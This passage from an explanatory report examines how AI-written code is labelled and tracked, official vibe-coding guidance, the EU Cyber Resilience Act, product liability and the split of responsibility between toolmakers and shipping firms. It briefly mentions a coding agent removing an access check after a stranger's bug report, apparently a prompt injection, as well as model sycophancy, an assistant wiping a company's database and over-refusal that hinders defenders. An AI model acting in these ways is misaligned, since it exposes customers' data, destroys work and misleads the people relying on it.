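CISA's minimum list of SBOM fields has none for AI authorship. The tool name field is for the tool that generated the SBOM. The producer field holds a single organisation, so the shop would be listed as the producer of its own software whether a person or an agent wrote it.

The usual AI label is a line in the commit message that names the tool as co-author. Users can delete it, and code pasted from a chatbot has no such line to begin with. A digital signature on the commit doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote the code, because an agent on a developer's computer may be able to sign with the developer's key. Authorship is also a matter of degree. A developer might rewrite half of the agent's function, or type every line after asking a model how to write it.

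A label on a commit is good evidence that an AI tool took part, since few people have a reason to fake one, but a missing label is only weak evidence that a person wrote the code alone. Suppose agents write 60% of a company's commits and 70% of those carry a label. The unlabelled commits then make up 58% of the total, and almost a third of them (18 out of 58) are AI-written. If 2% of the agents' commits and 1% of people's contain a flaw, the unlabelled group has a flaw rate of about 1.3%. Anyone who treated that group as human work would conclude that agents' commits were about 1.5 times as likely to be flawed as people's, when they are actually twice as likely.

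Researchers also have trouble identifying AI-written code. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* needed a separate step to identify vibe-coded applications before looking for their flaws. Missing labels are the main reason the Georgia Tech tracker's count is too low. A platform that runs agents under their own accounts could keep much better records of the work that passes through it.

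These records are most useful after someone finds a flaw. If a researcher publishes a vulnerability in the PDF package, the shop can search its SBOMs for the affected versions, then use build provenance to trace each release to its source code. If an SBOM is complete and the package isn't on it, the shop can rule that release out. The package's producer can also issue a machine-readable advisory stating whether the flaw affects a given product, which prevents unnecessary repairs.

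The missing ownership check would never appear in such an advisory. Once a customer reports it, an AI label lets the team find the agent's other changes and look for the same omission. A record of the agent's session would help more, especially if it includes the ticket, the model's version, the material the agent read and the name of the person who approved the change. It could show that the ticket left out who could open an invoice, which would mean the team needs better tickets. It could also show that the agent removed the check because of a stranger's bug report, which may have been an attack. Session records can contain passwords and customer data, so they need protection.

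### What official guidance asks

The most direct official advice on generated code is the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding*, issued on 26 October 2026. It is for anyone in an organisation who uses or oversees vibe coding, and its starting principle is that the user remains responsible for directing the work and validating the result. The Centre welcomes that people with little programming experience can now build software, but says that secure, production-ready code still requires technical expertise. The people who gain most from vibe coding are therefore often the least able to do the checking the Centre expects.

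Its second point is that oversight should match the risk. A prototype that uses no sensitive data needs less review and testing than a login tool that handles personal information. The invoice download is a small feature, but it handles names and addresses, so the shop should treat it more like the login tool. This is sensible advice for a team with few reviewers, provided someone who understands the data decides how risky each change is.

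For larger and more complex work, the Centre also recommends building a feature through a series of prompts rather than one detailed prompt, because the user can test the output at each stage. But flaws can build up across stages, as they did in MOSAIC-Bench, so a team that works this way should also review the combined result.

The fourth point is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. The Centre warns against treating the tool's agreement as proof that code is secure, and recommends asking neutral questions. "Who can open an invoice with this function?" is better than "This is secure, isn't it?" For security reviews, it may be better still to give up neutrality and tell the model to look for an attack, as Steinberg and Gal did. The publication also covers weak code review, supply chain integrity, code provenance, information leaks and malware in libraries.

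British officials have focused more on the companies that make the tools. In a speech on 24 March 2026, Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), urged the industry to develop safeguards so that AI coding tools become a net benefit to security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*. The Record quotes Horne as saying that developers must design and train the tools so that they "do not introduce or propagate unintended vulnerabilities". The NCSC has also asked, according to Computer Weekly, how to use conventional, predictable software to limit what generated code can do if it proves unsafe, an approach that resembles a sandbox.

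The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on software security code of practice* endorses Britain's code of practice for software vendors, which has 14 principles. The code applies to vendors' software in general, so it still applies when a vendor uses an agent. In the EU, eu-LISA warns that relying too heavily on agents without stringent review is likely to produce error-prone software with potentially severe security gaps. All of this is advice, and a company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring it.

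### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) imposes legal duties for hardware and software products on the EU market. Most of these duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The manufacturer still has these duties if an agent wrote the code.

The Act is taking effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem (TechInformed, *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September*, 2026). They must also send a fuller notification within 72 hours and, for a vulnerability, a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available.

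Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Manufacturers will then have to protect their products against unauthorised access, take care when choosing outside components, and keep an SBOM in their technical documentation. The Act requires the SBOM to cover at least the direct dependencies, whereas CISA wants the whole dependency tree. Many of the packages an agent brings in are indirect dependencies, so an SBOM that meets only the legal minimum could omit them.

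Older products are mostly exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date, but the reporting duty still applies to them. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) adds that the duty continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product. Manufacturers don't have to search their old software for flaws, since the duty depends on what they know. They can therefore leave old AI-written code unexamined, even though the latest models could audit it cheaply.

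The CRA probably doesn't cover the shop's website, because the Act excludes websites that don't support the functions of a product. If the shop also offers a phone app that fetches invoices, the app is probably a covered product, and the server that supplies the invoices may count as part of it. In either case, data protection law requires the shop to keep customers' personal data secure, and that law matters more for the invoice leak than any rule about software products.

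A coding agent that developers install is probably a product under the CRA too. Its maker would then have to report any actively exploited vulnerability in the agent itself, which might include a prompt injection weakness of the kind several vendors exclude from their bug bounties. But a flaw that the agent writes into the shop's app counts as a flaw in the shop's product.

### Compensation for damage

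The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December that year. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found that many countries were making little progress and that the draft laws already differed. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must also implement the directive.

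The Directive expressly covers software and AI, and it makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defective product even if they were not at fault. A manufacturer that carefully reviewed an agent's code could therefore still have to pay if a defect caused harm. The Directive is likely to lead to more claims, according to Inside Privacy (2026).

Individuals can claim without proving fault only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use for work. A breach of privacy alone isn't enough. If a flaw in the shop's app erased a customer's family photographs, the customer might have a claim under the Directive, but a customer whose invoice leaked would generally have to rely on data protection law.

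Records matter once a case reaches court, where session logs might show that the team tested the feature carefully or that it merged the agent's work without reading it. A judge can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't. A similar presumption applies if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage in question, so a breach of the CRA could make a claim easier to win.

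In many countries, the manufacturer also has a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. AI reviewers may make this harder to argue, because a court may not accept that a flaw was undiscoverable if a model available when the product shipped can find it for a few dollars.

A person with a claim might also want to sue the toolmaker. The Directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product, but it is unclear whether code an agent generates to order counts as the toolmaker's component or the shop's own work. The Directive doesn't yet apply to any product, so no court has decided the question under it. It is easier to argue that the toolmaker is responsible when the agent does the damage itself. Lawfare mentions a coding assistant that wiped out a company's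 database, but a company can't claim for that under the Directive, which compensates only individuals.

### US rules and vendors' terms

The United States has moved in the other direction. From 2024, software suppliers had to attest that they followed certain secure development practices before federal agencies could use their products. On 23 January 2026, the White House budget office ended that requirement with memorandum M-26-05, and each agency now sets its own requirements. The budget office called the old system "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes", according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026).

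Agencies can still use the attestation form or ask for an SBOM, as Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) explains. The law firm expects the change to create more uncertainty for suppliers. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner, who runs the software security industry group SAFECode, disputes that the form was especially burdensome, arguing that any company with a mature security programme would already meet the requirements. An attestation was only a company's own statement about its methods, so removing the requirement takes away a reason to adopt good practices more than it takes away a check on the code. The rule never applied to companies that don't sell software to the government.

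Contracts with toolmakers leave most of the risk with the customer. The terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 made customers responsible for deciding whether output suited their purpose, with human review where appropriate, and excluded most warranties. Both companies promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims but made no comparable promise about security flaws. Such terms affect what a business can recover from the toolmaker, but they don't reduce what it owes its own customers.

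### Refusals as a security control

No rule on shipped software counts a coding tool's refusals as evidence that the software is secure. CISA's SBOM has no field for them, and SLSA's levels don't depend on them. The EU Cyber Resilience Act applies to the product that reaches the market, so a manufacturer could not meet its duties by showing that its coding agent refuses to write ransomware, and it shouldn't be able to.

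Refusals do matter under the rules for the most capable AI models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Its code of practice includes cyberattacks among those risks and lists training a model to refuse certain requests as an example of a safeguard. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must meet the Act's requirements another way. The export-control order on Fable 5 also treated a gap in a model's safeguards as a security matter. The EU rules and the order both concern people who might misuse a model (route A), and neither sets a standard for the code that honest customers receive.

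### The toolmaker or the firm that ships

The main argument for holding the shipping firm responsible is that it knows more about the product than the toolmaker does and has more control over it. The shop knows that invoices are private, decides when to release the feature and can fix it afterwards, while the toolmaker may never learn that the code went into a product. A harmed customer also needs one identifiable company to claim against, and would struggle to prove which model wrote a particular line. Heavy liability could also lead toolmakers to refuse work on passwords or permissions, adding to the over-refusal that already hinders defenders.

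One argument for making toolmakers pay for some of the damage from insecure code is that a toolmaker can prevent the same mistake for all its customers at once. It can test its model on thousands of tasks, while a small shop sees only its own code and can't negotiate the contract. Toolmakers also advertise to people who can't read code, so terms that leave all the checking to those customers are hard to defend. Having to pay would also give toolmakers a stronger reason to train models to write secure code, as Horne wants.

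Economists often argue that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. For generated code, who that is depends on the flaw. The toolmaker is well placed to prevent SQL injection, but only the firm shipping the code can say who is allowed to open an invoice. A fair division might make toolmakers liable for well-known mistakes that a competent programmer would avoid without being told, and firms liable for flaws that arise because they never gave the tool a rule it needed. Courts would still have to decide which kind of mistake had occurred, and the record of what the developer asked for would often be the best evidence.
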